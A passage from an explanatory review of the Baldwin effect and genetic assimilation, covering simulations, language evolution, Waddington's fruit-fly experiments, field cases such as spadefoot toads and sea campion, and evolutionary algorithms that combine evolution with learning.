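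Selection also favoured innate alleles for elements that others depend on. In the Levallois technique for making stone tools, for example, the toolmaker shapes a block of stone precisely and then detaches the tool with a final blow, which is useless without the shaping. When Morgan and colleagues arranged the ten elements in a chain, with each depending on the one before, the early elements became innate more often than the late ones.

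They then replaced the simulated learners with people. In each of 40 generations, 60 participants spent 15 seconds studying which of eight drawings of amoebas were "good", then classified them from memory. Each participant had simulated genes inherited from two participants in the previous generation. If a participant had an innate allele for an amoeba, that amoeba was marked correct whatever they answered.

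| Rule for "good" amoebas | Correct without genetic help | Innate alleles at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 99% | 28% |
| Two features combined | 89% | 42% |
| One feature with exceptions | 85% | 60% |

Selection barely affected the easiest rule, under which the share of innate alleles was close to the 25% that mutation alone would have produced. Under the hardest rule, innate alleles reached 76% for the exceptions and 55% for the other amoebas. The participants' errors were realistic, but the genetics was artificial and selection was severe, since a single uncorrected mistake reduced fitness by 58%. The experiment is good evidence that human learning is uneven enough to direct selection towards particular parts of a task, but it doesn't show how often this has happened.

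Culture changed the share of alleles that became innate in a model by Morgan and colleagues. The chance of learning an element rose with the proportion of the previous generation that had it, from a minimum when nobody did to a maximum when everybody did. The maximum affected this share about six times as much as the minimum, because the elements became common either way. If an element was impossible to learn even when everyone had it, about 90% of alleles ended up innate. If it was certain to be learned when everyone had it, the figure was about 10%, the level set by mutation.

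In runs where learning became effective only after most of the population had the trait, innate alleles spread first and made the trait common. Learning then became reliable, which weakened selection for the innate alleles, and they declined. Papineau's argument that social learning helps traits become innate may therefore describe the beginning of the process better than its end.

### Learning can change which genotype evolves

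In the cases so far, inherited traits have either evolved towards what animals learn or stayed the same. Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing (2019), in *How learning can change the course of evolution*, found that they can also evolve in a different direction, and called this the "Baldwin veering effect". Their simulated animals eat two kinds of food, each plentiful in turn. An animal that is good at gathering one kind is bad at gathering the other. Each animal inherits an aptitude between 0 and 1, with one extreme best for each food, and learning can shift its skill away from the inherited value.

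When the seasons were short, animals that could not learn split into two groups of specialists, one for each food. Learners evolved an innate aptitude near the middle, from which they learned to specialize in whichever food was plentiful, so neither speciality became innate. When the seasons were long, the learners' genes also evolved towards specializing in the plentiful food.

Aguilar and colleagues explain the result with a formula. If both foods are equally common over the year, an animal with aptitude α that can shift its skill by up to δ has fitness

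½·min(1, α + δ)^q + ½·min(1, 1 − α + δ)^q,

minus a cost of plasticity that does not depend on α. When q is greater than 1, specialising pays. Take q = 2 and ignore the cost. Without learning, an aptitude of 1 gives a fitness of 0.5, and an aptitude of 0.5 gives only 0.25. If learning can shift skill by 0.5, the specialist's fitness rises to 0.625, but the animal in the middle can now reach both extremes and has a fitness of 1. For smaller values of δ, the best aptitudes are δ and 1 − δ, so they move inwards as learning improves. Beyond 0.5, a range of aptitudes does equally well, which is the hiding effect again.

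The result depends on q, although Aguilar and colleagues say it does not. When q is less than 1, the middle is the best place even without learning, so learning does not change where evolution leads. The effect also requires animals to learn fast enough, relative to the seasons, to adjust to both foods.

### Biases instead of behaviours

The foragers inherited a good starting point for learning. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney makes the more general claim that learning and instinct are two ends of one scale. In machine learning, a learner's bias is everything apart from the data that affects what it concludes. The conclusions of a learner with a weak bias depend almost entirely on its experience, while a learner with a very strong bias reaches the same conclusion whatever happens. Turney therefore describes instinct as strongly biased learning. Evolution can move along this scale gradually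 by strengthening or weakening a bias, without replacing a learning circuit with a hard-wired one.

In Turney's simulation, an individual must give the right yes-or-no answer to 32 questions. It first sees an example answer to each, but some of the examples are wrong. For every question, its genes specify a preferred answer and the strength of its bias, which is the probability of giving that answer when the example differs. Only individuals that pass a test on all 32 questions have offspring, and the test contains random errors too.

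Learning here reduces accuracy instead of taking time. If 1% of the answers are wrong, an individual with the correct instincts passes the test with probability 0.99^32, or 72%. One that relies entirely on its examples passes only 53% of the time, because errors in both the examples and the test affect it. But a strong bias towards wrong answers makes an individual fail. When Turney started the population with strong biases in random directions, the first success came in generation 559, compared with generation 5 when bias strengths were random. Weak biases did better early on, and selection strengthened them only after most of the preferred answers were correct.

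Final bias strength averaged 0.79 when 1% of the answers were wrong, but 0.54 when 0.1% were. Mutation alone would have pushed it towards 0.5, so accurate learning left only weak selection for a stronger bias. None of the populations evolved pure instinct.

In this simulation, a full-strength bias is the same as a fixed answer, so the model does not show that evolution favours general tendencies over specific behaviours. Downing's argument suggests that it might, because a slight preference or a better memory may need only a few mutations when a finished skill needs many. Such a tendency can also remain useful when a changing environment alters the details of the skill.

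### Language as the hard case

Children learn the language around them quickly and from limited examples, so many linguists suspect that part of grammar is innate. If it is, its evolution is hard to explain, because a mutation that gave one person a better grammar would be useless if nobody else could understand what that person said.

The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that learning removes the difficulty. Other people could work out the new constructions with some effort, so the mutant would benefit at once. Selection would then favour anyone who needed less effort, until understanding became automatic. The computational linguist Ted Briscoe supported a similar view with simulations in which languages and the procedures for learning them evolved together. Although the languages changed faster than the genes, selection still favoured learning procedures that suited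 the languages. This view requires that some features of language remain stable for many generations and that small genetic changes make those features easier to learn. Yamauchi's objection to the Baldwin effect in language concerns the second requirement.

Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen argued against the first. They called language a "moving target", because many of its features are arbitrary and can change much faster than genes. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes their model, in which a feature of the language has two variants. One allele makes the first variant easy to learn and the second hard, another does the opposite, and a neutral allele makes both moderately difficult. When the language changes fast enough, the biased alleles do not take over.

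Suppose, for illustration, that people with a biased allele have 10% more children than neutral people when the language suits them, and 10% fewer when it does not. If the language stays the same for 20 generations, the biased allele becomes nearly seven times as common relative to the neutral one. If the language switches every generation, the ratio of biased to neutral alleles is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 every two generations, so it falls by about 10% over the same period.

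This argument holds only if every feature that might become innate changes faster than selection can follow. That is plausible for vocabulary and word order, but less so for features that all languages share because communication would suffer without them. The argument also depends on genes having little influence on how languages change. De Boer and Thompson (2018), in *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, confirmed mathematically that fast cultural change makes genetic adaptation less likely, but the effect was weaker in large populations and where biology and culture were more closely linked.

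*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* summarises other objections from Számadó and colleagues. Genetic adaptation can be fast when a population has enough variation, and human genomes appear to have changed more than 100 times faster over the last 40,000 years than during most of human evolution. That figure covers the whole genome, so it does not show that any gene kept up with a language. They also point out that the immune system copes with germs that evolve quickly. This example may better support the opposing view, since the immune system copes largely by adjusting during an individual's life.

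The similarity between speakers is better evidence for the moving-target view. Some languages use tones or clicks, and Straits Salish, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has no distinction between nouns and verbs. Yet Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues (2012) emphasise in *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* that the speakers of such different languages are biologically very uniform. Yamauchi adds that children have no trouble acquiring any natural language. If genes had adapted to the details of local languages, children should find their ancestors' language easier to learn than others. This evidence leaves open whether genes adapted to features that all languages share.

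Terrence Deacon argues that learning can shield genes from selection, much as eating fruit shielded a gene needed to make vitamin C. Our distant primate ancestors got plenty of the vitamin from their food, so mutations that disabled the gene did no harm and it stopped working. Selection acted instead on abilities that helped them find fruit. Similarly, if children can learn grammar from the people around them, genes that specify grammar bring no advantage and may decay, while selection favours whatever makes children better at learning from others. This argument would apply even to a language that never changed.

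Deacon's argument works only if learning is so reliable that children with and without the helpful genes do about equally well. Simulations of culture by Morgan and colleagues partly support it. Fewer innate alleles remained as cultural learning improved, but as long as learning sometimes failed, these alleles stayed more common than mutation alone would have made them.

Culture can also shield genes from selection by exaggerating small differences. If learners slightly prefer one pattern, each generation may use it a little more than the last, until the whole community does. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* reports mathematical work showing that a very weak innate bias is enough to produce this effect. A child with a stronger bias would grow up with the same language and gain no advantage. This limits Turney's idea, since selection might create a bias without then strengthening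 it.

Several human traits look like adaptations for speech. *The interaction engine* lists fine nervous control of breathing and the vocal tract, hearing tuned to the frequencies of speech, and brain pathways for imitating sounds. These traits would be useful for almost any spoken language, so they could have evolved while particular languages came and went. The paper attributes most of the complexity of language to culture, because languages differ at every level from sounds to syntax. It is harder to establish that any rules of grammar are innate. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that a mental ability used for language did not necessarily evolve for language, just as the abilities used for chess did not evolve for chess.

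## Experiments and field studies on living organisms

Once every animal in a species performs a behaviour by instinct, biologists cannot go back and check whether its ancestors had to learn it. Levis and Pfennig, in *Evaluating ‘Plasticity-First’ Evolution in Nature* (2016), suggest using a living relative that has kept the old way of life as a stand-in for the ancestor. Researchers raise several families of the relative and of the descendants in both the old and the new environment. If the trait began as a plastic response, they should find four things:

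1. The relative develops the trait, or a rough version of it, in the new environment.
2. The new environment exposes hidden genetic variation in the relative, so that its families differ more from one another there than they do at home.
3. In the descendants, the trait has changed its form or its dependence on the cue. If it now develops without the cue, it has undergone genetic assimilation.
4. When both meet the cue, the descendants produce a better version of the trait than the relative does.

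A case that meets only one of these criteria is weak evidence. Many species respond to a new environment, and a population can lose such a response through genetic drift. Levis and Pfennig consider the improved version of the trait essential for ruling out other explanations, and hidden variation the least important of the four criteria.

Watkins asked whether selection would have produced the same trait anyway, and even a case that meets all four may not show this. To find out, biologists have to compare populations with and without the plastic response under the same selection. They have done this in the laboratory with fruit flies.

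Only two of the studies described here, both on fruit flies, tested what animals learn. The others examined how bodies respond to heat, food, salt or metal, so they can show that assimilation happens, but not that it happens to learned habits.

### Waddington's missing veins

The classic demonstration of genetic assimilation used a defect in the wings of fruit flies. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) heated pupae of a wild strain from Edinburgh to 40°C for four hours, starting 17 to 23 hours after their cases had formed. About a third became adults in which one of the small crossveins linking the long veins of the wing was broken or missing. None of the unheated flies had the defect.

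Waddington then bred two lines, heating the pupae in every generation. He chose only flies with the defect as parents for the upward line, and only flies with normal wings for the downward line.

| Generation | Defect in upward line | Defect in downward line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 21 | 97% | 27% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

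The jump at generation 5 is partly due to a change in method. Waddington had found that pupae were most sensitive between 21 and 23 hours, and from then on he heated only pupae of that age. The response nearly doubled even in the downward line, where he was selecting against it. The figures from generation 5 onwards are comparable and show a steady rise in the upward line. Waddington could not explain why the defect became more common again in the downward line after generation 16.

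In each generation, he also left some pupae from the upward line unheated. They all developed normal wings until generation 14, when a few had the defect. By generation 16, 1–2% had it. Waddington mated the flies with the defect together, and by further selection among their descendants he produced four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the defect at 25°C without heat shock. At 18°C, nearly all did.

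Waddington proposed that many genes each add a little to the tendency to lose the vein, but that in the original flies they never added up to enough to cross a threshold. To see how this could work, suppose with invented numbers that the tendency follows a bell curve, and that an unheated fly loses the vein only if it is at least four standard deviations above the original average. Only about one fly in 30,000 is, so nobody would be likely to see one. Heat lowers the threshold to 0.4 standard deviations above that average, so a third of the flies lose the vein. Breeding from them raises the average tendency. By the time 85% of heated flies respond, the average has risen by about 1.4 standard deviations, and roughly one unheated fly in 200 crosses the original threshold.

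In this account, the heat lets selection act on genetic differences in many flies at once. Levis and Pfennig consider this a major advantage of traits that begin with a change in the environment. A new mutation starts in a single individual, whereas Waddington had 747 flies with the defect in the first generation.

Waddington's result did not depend on Mayley's condition that plasticity must carry a disadvantage. He heated every pupa from which he bred the upward line, so a fly that could lose the vein without heat had no advantage over one that reliably lost it with heat. The first unheated flies with the defect were a by-product of selection for a stronger response. Such selection is possible only while some individuals still fail to respond. Waddington later raised the frequency of the defect among unheated flies from 1–2% to 67% or more by breeding directly from those that had it.

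Crosses between the lines supported the idea that many genes were involved. In one test, about 40% of males with an X chromosome from a line with the defect lacked the vein, compared with 2 of 480 males without that chromosome. But the effect did not come from a single place on the X chromosome, and other chromosomes contributed too. Waddington thought it very unlikely that so many new mutations could have arisen and spread in so few generations. He added that even if heat did cause mutations, this would not show that the environment produces useful ones, since there was no reason to think that a missing vein helps a fly survive heat.

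### Were the genes there from the start?

Waddington had to infer that the original population already contained the genes. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) checked this by sequencing the DNA of flies before and after a similar experiment. They selected for extra wing veins, whereas Waddington selected for missing ones, so the genes they found may not be those that changed in his flies.

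Researchers used four inbred lines of flies, each with little genetic variation, and a mixed population made by crossing all four. They heated the pupae to 40°C for four hours and bred from the flies with extra wing veins. In the mixed population, unheated offspring had extra veins from the eighth generation onwards, and further selection without heat spread the trait to every fly. In a second run, with stronger selection from the start, almost all the heated flies had extra veins after three generations.

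The inbred lines did much worse. Two died out after three generations of heating, and a third, D208, never assimilated the trait. The fourth, D907, did assimilate it. D907 had started with 3.9 times as much genetic variation as D208, and most of the DNA variants that selection affected in it lay in one large stretch of a chromosome. This stretch was inverted, or ran in the opposite direction, in about 30% of the copies in the original population. Inverted and normal copies rarely exchange genes, which had probably preserved the differences between them despite the inbreeding.

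Other researchers had suggested that heat might cause new mutations by activating transposable elements, pieces of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome. Genes to Genomes, a blog of the Genetics Society of America, reports that Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure with modern sequencing and found that newly arising mutations can also drive assimilation.

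Sabarís and colleagues found no sign of this in their own flies. The lines with heated ancestors had about as many new insertions as the others. No new insertion in the assimilated lines had reached a frequency of 50%, and only eight had passed 10%. None of those eight lay in the coding part of a gene or near a gene whose activity had changed.

An insertion in the gene *Cad96Ca* that was already present in the original flies seems to have mattered much more. It became more common in every line selected for extra veins, and the gene became less active in these lines. When the researchers reduced the gene's activity in other flies, those flies grew extra veins. In the mixed population, changes in several other genes strengthened the effect.

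For extra veins, selection on existing variants was enough, and mutations caused by heat contributed little if anything. Fanti and Piacentini may still be right about their flies, since new mutations might matter more in a population that lacks useful variants. Sabarís and colleagues ran the selection on D907 only once. They leave open whether inherited changes in gene activity that do not alter the DNA sequence play some part in more varied populations.

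Their most informative comparison was with flies whose ancestors they had never heated. Some unheated flies had extra veins anyway, and by breeding from these the researchers produced the trait without heat in both D907 and the mixed population. Waddington could not have run this control, because none of his unheated flies had the defect at the start.

In D907, two of the main genes changed in the same way with and without heat, and Sabarís and colleagues conclude that the environment was irrelevant in this case. In the mixed population, some of the genes that changed differed between the two conditions, so heat had affected which variants selection favoured. This is a modest Baldwin effect in the broad sense, because plasticity altered which genes were involved in evolving the trait, but the trait could also evolve without it.

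### Flies that learned to avoid a fruit

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, carried out the most direct test of whether learning changes the evolution of an inborn behaviour. Their flies chose where to lay eggs, on a jelly made with orange juice or on one made with pineapple juice. For lines that they selected to prefer pineapple and allowed to learn, each generation went as follows:

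1. Put 150 adult flies in a dark cage with a dish of each jelly for three hours. Add quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, to the orange jelly.
2. Replace both dishes with fresh ones that contain no quinine, and do so again three hours later.
3. Breed the next generation from 250 eggs that the flies lay on pineapple in the last three hours.
4. Raise all the larvae on the same cornmeal food, so that their diet cannot give them a preference for either fruit.

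A fly that remembered the bitter orange jelly would keep avoiding it after the quinine was gone, and would lay more of the eggs used to breed the next generation. Other lines went through the same procedure without quinine, so those flies had no cue for choosing between the fruits. Mery and Kawecki also ran both versions with the fruits reversed, making four treatments, and began with eight separate lines for each.

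After 23 generations, they tested flies that had never encountered quinine. The table shows the percentage of eggs that the flies laid on the favoured fruit, as reported by Paenke and colleagues.

| Favoured fruit | At the start | After selection without learning | After selection with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning roughly doubled the evolutionary change towards pineapple, from 6 percentage points to 13, but reduced the change towards orange from 14 points to 8. If learning had no real effect, chance would produce a difference as large as the one for pineapple about once in 40 such experiments, and one as large as that for orange about once in 22. The evidence that the effect of learning depends on the direction of selection is stronger, because chance would produce so large a contrast between the two fruits only about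 once in 270 experiments.

At generation 27, an insecticide accident destroyed 14 of the 39 remaining lines, including the control lines. Mery and Kawecki tested the survivors at generation 46. The difference for orange was still clear. The difference for pineapple was statistically significant only when they combined results from two test periods, although all four surviving learning lines laid a larger share of their eggs on pineapple (45–52%) than any of the non-learning lines (41–43%). The non-learning lines were back to about where they had started, so selection for pineapple without learning had almost no lasting effect.

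The ability to learn evolved as well. The original flies had shown no detectable response to the training, but by generation 46 both sets of learning lines responded to it, and the non-learning lines still did not. This happened even though the best choice never changed. Biologists had usually argued that selection favours learning only when the best choice keeps changing. Papaj's model, however, had predicted the result, because learning remains useful as long as the inborn preference falls short of the ideal, and these flies were still far from laying all their eggs on one fruit. The experiment therefore shows an inborn preference and the ability to learn increasing together, rather than a previously learned habit becoming an instinct.

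#### Why the two fruits gave opposite results

Learning would have this effect if the flies with the strongest inborn preference for the favoured fruit gained the most from it when that fruit was pineapple and the least when it was orange. In the terms of Paenke and colleagues, the gain function would have risen for pineapple and fallen for orange. Mery and Kawecki could not test this because they had no measurements of individual flies. The pineapple lines that learned best did tend to have the strongest inborn preference for pineapple, but with only eight lines the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

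Another possible explanation is that the flies tend to lay eggs where others have already laid. At the start, most eggs went on orange, so a fly with a rare gene for preferring pineapple might have followed the other flies and gained nothing from the gene. If training moved the others to pineapple, the gene could take effect. This resembles Papineau's point about gulls, that the behaviour of the rest of the flock determines whether a gene is useful. But the flies' original preference for orange was only 58% to 42%, and Mery and Kawecki doubt that this was strong enough to matter.

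The quinine may also have affected selection directly. If it harmed the flies' later eggs, flies with an inborn dislike of orange would have benefited from avoiding it, whether or not they learned anything. Mery and Kawecki never saw such harm, and it should also have strengthened the preference for orange in the other lines, which did not happen. Still, they could not rule out some effect. Lines that met quinine equally often in both fruits would have helped to separate the effects of learning from those of the quinine itself, but the experiment had none.

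Every explanation that relies on learning has a further problem. Mery and Kawecki trained flies from the pineapple lines to avoid orange, the training used in every generation of the experiment. The flies showed no detectable response in the last three hours, when they laid the eggs that counted for selection. They did respond when trained to avoid pineapple, which their ancestors had never had to do. If training against orange had no effect, it is hard to see how learning could have sped up their evolution.

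Mery and Kawecki suggest that the response may have been stronger in earlier generations, or that only a few flies learned. If one fly in ten responded, the average would hardly change, but if those flies also had the strongest inborn preference for pineapple, their genes would still spread faster. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither has direct evidence. The experiment shows that the training changed what the flies inherited, but how it did so remains uncertain.

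#### What flies find easy to learn

Natural selection can also change which lessons an animal learns easily. In the 1960s the psychologist John Garcia showed that rats readily learn to connect illness with a taste, but not with a light. A University of Minnesota press release, *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), describes how Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens produced a similar difference in fruit flies. They kept populations for 40 generations in environments designed to favour connecting quinine with either a colour or an odour. Some populations evolved to learn the connection with colour, and others the connection with odour.

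Dunlap and Stephens conclude that animals evolve to learn from the kinds of signal that have been reliable over many generations. This is close to Turney's idea that evolution can strengthen a bias in learning without replacing learning with a fixed response. Their flies still had to learn which choice to avoid, so the experiment supports the idea that a readiness to learn evolved rather than an instinct.

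### Cases from the wild

The evidence for assimilation in nature is less direct. Tadpoles of the spadefoot toads in the genus *Spea* normally eat mostly detritus, but a young tadpole that eats shrimp or other tadpoles can turn into a carnivore with a different body and a shorter gut. Levis and Pfennig compare these toads with Couch's spadefoot, a related species that produces no carnivores, which they use as a stand-in for the toads' ancestor.

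When researchers fed shrimp to Couch's spadefoot tadpoles, the tadpoles' guts varied more in length. Gut length also became more heritable, as expected if the diet exposed hidden genetic variation. On the same food, *Spea* tadpoles consistently grew shorter guts and their gut cells multiplied faster, which suggests that selection had refined a once haphazard response.

In some places, the response has nearly disappeared. Where only one *Spea* species lives, it produces both kinds of tadpole, but where two live together, one produces mostly carnivores and the other mostly detritus-eaters, whatever food is available. This reduces competition between them. The near loss of the response is the part of the case that most resembles genetic assimilation. But Levis and Pfennig warn that Couch's spadefoot may have lost a carnivorous form, which would make it a poor guide to the ancestor. They also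 consider there to be only limited evidence that *Spea* produces a better version of the trait.

Mexican cavefish provide a more convenient comparison, because surface-dwelling fish of the same species still exist. The cave populations have lost their eyes. Cave water conducts electricity less well than surface water, and surface fish raised in such water vary more in eye size. So do surface fish in which researchers partly block HSP90, a protein that helps other proteins keep their shape. When the researchers bred from the treated fish with the smallest eyes, the descendants also had small eyes, even without the treatment. As in Waddington's experiment, disturbing development had revealed genetic differences that selection could then act on.

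Cavefish also find food better in the dark than surface fish do. Levis and Pfennig hesitate to count this as an improvement in the trait itself, because the advantage may come from a better sense of smell rather than smaller eyes.

They list 21 natural cases that meet at least two of their criteria. Only three meet all four: *Spea*, the cavefish (which they list with a question mark), and sticklebacks that have adapted to fresh water through changes in growth and salt tolerance. Most of the rest show that the relative has a plastic response and that the descendants have changed, but not that the descendants produce a better version of the trait.

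Few of the 21 cases involve behaviour, and the one most clearly linked to learning is the song of city birds such as great tits. This case meets two criteria, but there is no evidence that the descendants sing a better version. The field evidence is therefore moderately good for plasticity in general but very limited for learning.

#### Plants on abandoned mines

The sea campion, *Silene uniflora*, usually grows on coasts, but several populations have independently colonised the waste from abandoned zinc mines, where the soil is highly poisonous to plants. In *Plastic responses to past environments shape adaptation to novel selection pressures*, Coates, Comeault and colleagues (2025) compared two mine populations, one in Wales and one in England, with nearby coastal populations. They grew the plants in water with or without added salt, measured gene activity in their roots, and reanalysed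 a similar experiment with zinc.

Zinc changed the activity of 10,933 genes in both coastal populations, nearly half of those analyzed, and most of the changes seemed unhelpful. It changed the activity of only 143 in both mine populations. Another 124 genes had a new level of activity in both mine populations even without zinc. Earlier work by Wood and colleagues had found that close to half of these 124 were cases of assimilation, in which the mine plants always have a level of activity that coastal plants reach only in response to zinc.

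That proportion is only about twice what chance would produce. Zinc affects nearly half of the coastal plants' genes, and a gene's activity can go either up or down, so roughly a quarter of any set of genes would match in direction by chance.

Coates and colleagues found a more surprising pattern in the response to salt, which coastal plants are exposed to through sea spray. In 30 of the 124 genes, or 24%, the permanent level of activity in mine plants resembled the coastal plants' response to salt and not their response to zinc. The researchers call this "genetic adoption". Salt affects only about 4% of the coastal plants' genes, so by the same rough calculation, about 2% would be expected by chance. The mine plants had also evolved new responses to zinc in 91 genes, and in 28 of these the new response resembled the old response to salt. Of the 957 genes that respond to salt in both coastal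 populations, only 132 still respond to it in the mine plants.

According to Coates and colleagues, neither pattern is a Baldwin effect, because zinc did not trigger the useful response in the ancestors, so it could not have helped them when they first reached the mines. In the broad sense used here, both patterns would count if the old response to salt made it easier for the plants to adapt to zinc. The resemblance between the two responses suggests that it did, but does not prove it. Salt and zinc damage plants in some of the same ways, so selection for zinc tolerance might have altered many of the same genes even in a plant that had never adjusted them in response to salt.

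## Algorithms that combine evolution with learning

A programmer can let simulated organisms inherit what their parents learned by copying a string of numbers, whereas biologists cannot make a fruit fly's genes carry what it has learned. Researchers can therefore run the same evolutionary process with this inheritance, as Lamarck proposed, and without it, as Baldwin did, and compare the results.

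An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, makes altered copies of them, and retains those that score best. To add learning, the programmer inserts a step that tries to improve each new candidate before scoring it. The three versions differ only in what they score and what they pass on:

```
child   = mutate(parent)
learned = learn(child)          (the Darwinian version skips this line)

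Darwinian:    score = fitness(child)       pass on child
Baldwinian:   score = fitness(learned)     pass on child
Lamarckian:   score = fitness(learned)     pass on learned
```

The names can mislead, because "Darwinian" in computing often just means that an algorithm has no learning step, whereas in biology the Baldwin effect is itself Darwinian.

Lamarckian inheritance is easy to implement in a computer when learning changes the same string that offspring inherit, because the problem in Turney's stretched-neck example does not arise. But sometimes the string contains instructions for building something else, such as a robot. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) point out in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* that translating a learned improvement back into those instructions is a difficult design problem and may be impossible.

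### A test on graphs

Benito and colleagues compared the three versions on two problems about graphs, which are sets of points with lines linking some of them. The independent-set problem is to find the largest set of points in which no two are linked. The maximum-cut problem is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups.

Each candidate solution was a string of 1s and 0s, with one digit for each point in the graph. Learning was a local search, which repeatedly makes the best available small change until no such change improves the solution. The researchers first tuned each version's settings on separate graphs. They then tested each version on 7,500 graphs in each of six datasets, with three runs per graph and a limit of 40,000 fitness evaluations per run. The table shows the mean scores on large random graphs, which had 700 to 1,200 points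 each.

| Method | Independent set | Maximum cut |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 30.7 | 23,549 |
| Lamarckian | 37.8 | 23,862 |
| Baldwinian | 42.1 | 23,857 |
| Specialised solver | 45.6 | 23,884 |

Learning helped on both problems. On maximum cut, it made almost no difference whether offspring inherited the improvements. On the independent-set problem, the Baldwinian version scored 11% higher than the Lamarckian one on one kind of graph. On the other two kinds, the gap was about 3% or less, and in one dataset the Lamarckian version was slightly ahead.

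The form of the local search may explain much of the gap. On the independent-set problem, the search only removes points, stopping when no two of the remaining ones are linked. A Lamarckian child passes on this reduced set, so its descendants can recover the removed points only through mutation or crossover. A Baldwinian child passes on the full set, and a later mutation may change which points the search removes. Benito and colleagues also found that Baldwinian populations stayed more diverse than Lamarckian ones. But diversity alone was not enough, since the Darwinian populations were also more diverse than the Lamarckian ones and scored worse.

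A whole local search counted as one evaluation, so runs with equal budgets took different amounts of computing time. A Lamarckian child starts close to its parent's improved solution and needs little more work, while a Baldwinian child must repeat most of its parent's learning. On one set of large graphs, an average independent-set run took 19.7 seconds for the Baldwinian version and 3.4 seconds for the Lamarckian one. With equal time, the Lamarckian version could have produced several times as many offspring, but it is unclear from the results how much of the gap that would have closed.

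### Escaping from traps

Benito and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how passing on the unimproved child can be an advantage. It concerns an artificial problem whose solution is a string of n 1s, divided into blocks of length k. Each completed block at the start of the string scores k points. The first incomplete block scores k − 1 points minus the number of 1s in it. With blocks of three, 000 scores 2 points, 001 scores 1 and 011 scores 0, although 111 would score 3 and allow the next block to start scoring. Selection therefore draws the string towards 000, the genotype furthest from the solution.

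The algorithm has one parent and produces one child at a time, flipping each digit with probability 1/n. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

- In the Darwinian version, one mutation must flip all three digits at once, which has a probability of roughly 1/n³.
- In the Lamarckian version, a mutation to 011 is enough, because local search then finds 111. But if the mutation produces 001, local search changes it back to 000 before the child passes anything on. Two digits must therefore flip together, with a probability of roughly 1/n².
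- In the Baldwinian version, local search also leads from 001 back to 000, so the child's score equals its parent's and the algorithm accepts it. But the child passes on 001. A later mutation can then produce 011, from which local search reaches 111, so the digits can flip one at a time.

The string has n/k blocks to complete. For a fixed block length, the number of children needed grows in proportion to n^(k+1) in the Darwinian version, n^k in the Lamarckian version and n² in the Baldwinian version. With n = 100 and k = 5, and ignoring constant multipliers, these are a trillion, ten billion and ten thousand. In the Baldwinian version, the block length does not affect the exponent, but it may affect the multiplier, because longer blocks have more combinations to search.

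As in Borenstein's model, the hiding effect helps the genotype cross a valley. But in blocks that are already solved, it also removes the advantage of inheriting 111 over 011, because local search can turn 011 into 111. These blocks keep drifting between complete and almost complete, so every child has to complete many of them again through learning.

That repeated work matters when the researchers count fitness evaluations instead of children. They assume each step of local search tries all n single-digit changes, which takes n evaluations. A Lamarckian child needs only a few steps on average, but a Baldwinian child needs a number of steps proportional to n, and therefore about n² evaluations.

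| Version | Children needed | Fitness evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | n^(k+1) | n^(k+1) |
| Lamarckian | n^k | at most n^(k+1) |
| Baldwinian | n² | n⁴ |

By this count, the Baldwinian version is the slowest for blocks of two, ties with the others for blocks of three, and is the fastest for blocks of four or more. A better local search would reduce the number of evaluations, but the Lamarckian version would still need at least n^k, so the Baldwinian version would still be faster for blocks of five or more. The theorem applies to a problem made entirely of traps. On a problem with few traps, repeating the learning in every generation may be mostly wasted.

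Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, complains that most earlier studies ignored the evaluation steps used by learning. He set the same limit on total steps for a Lamarckian algorithm, which combines evolution with local search, and for evolution alone. The first task was to evolve a circuit of 400 logic gates that tests whether the number of 1s among five inputs is even. Evolution alone used 57.7 million steps on average, and the Lamarckian algorithm used 5.4 million. But local search without competition between individuals used only 8.8 million, so most of the reduction came from local search. On a second task, balancing two poles on a moving cart, the Lamarckian algorithm was only slightly faster than evolution alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Pagliuca added noise to the fitness scores, however, the Lamarckian algorithm did clearly better, scoring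 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.84 for evolution alone.

### Bodies that evolve and controllers that learn

The graph algorithms inherit and improve the same string. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, separated the two by letting evolution design a simulated body and leaving all of its movement to learning. The genotype specifies a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, including their size, density and joints. The controller is a neural network that starts with random settings in every newborn and improves by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The procedure was:

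1. Create 576 random bodies and let each learn through 5 million interactions with its surroundings.
2. Take the average reward at the end of learning as the body's fitness.
3. Draw four bodies at random and make a mutated copy of the fittest, for example with an extra pair of limbs.
4. Let the copy learn from scratch, add it to the population and remove the oldest body.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until about 4,000 bodies have learned, which takes about ten generations.

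The researchers did this in three environments: flat ground; rough ground with hills, steps and rubble; and similar rough ground where the body also had to push a box. In all three, later bodies learned faster. The researchers measured how long the ancestors of the best final bodies had taken to reach a standard that only the top quarter of the original population had met. Within ten generations, this time had halved. In one lineage on flat ground, an eighth-generation body matched the final performance of its first-generation ancestor in a fifth of the time.

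Gupta and colleagues found that behaviour ancestors learned late in life appeared early in the lives of their descendants, although no controller had passed from parent to child. They call this a morphological Baldwin effect, where morphology means the form of the body. Agents whose bodies evolved on rough ground with a box learned seven out of eight new tasks better than agents whose bodies evolved on flat ground.

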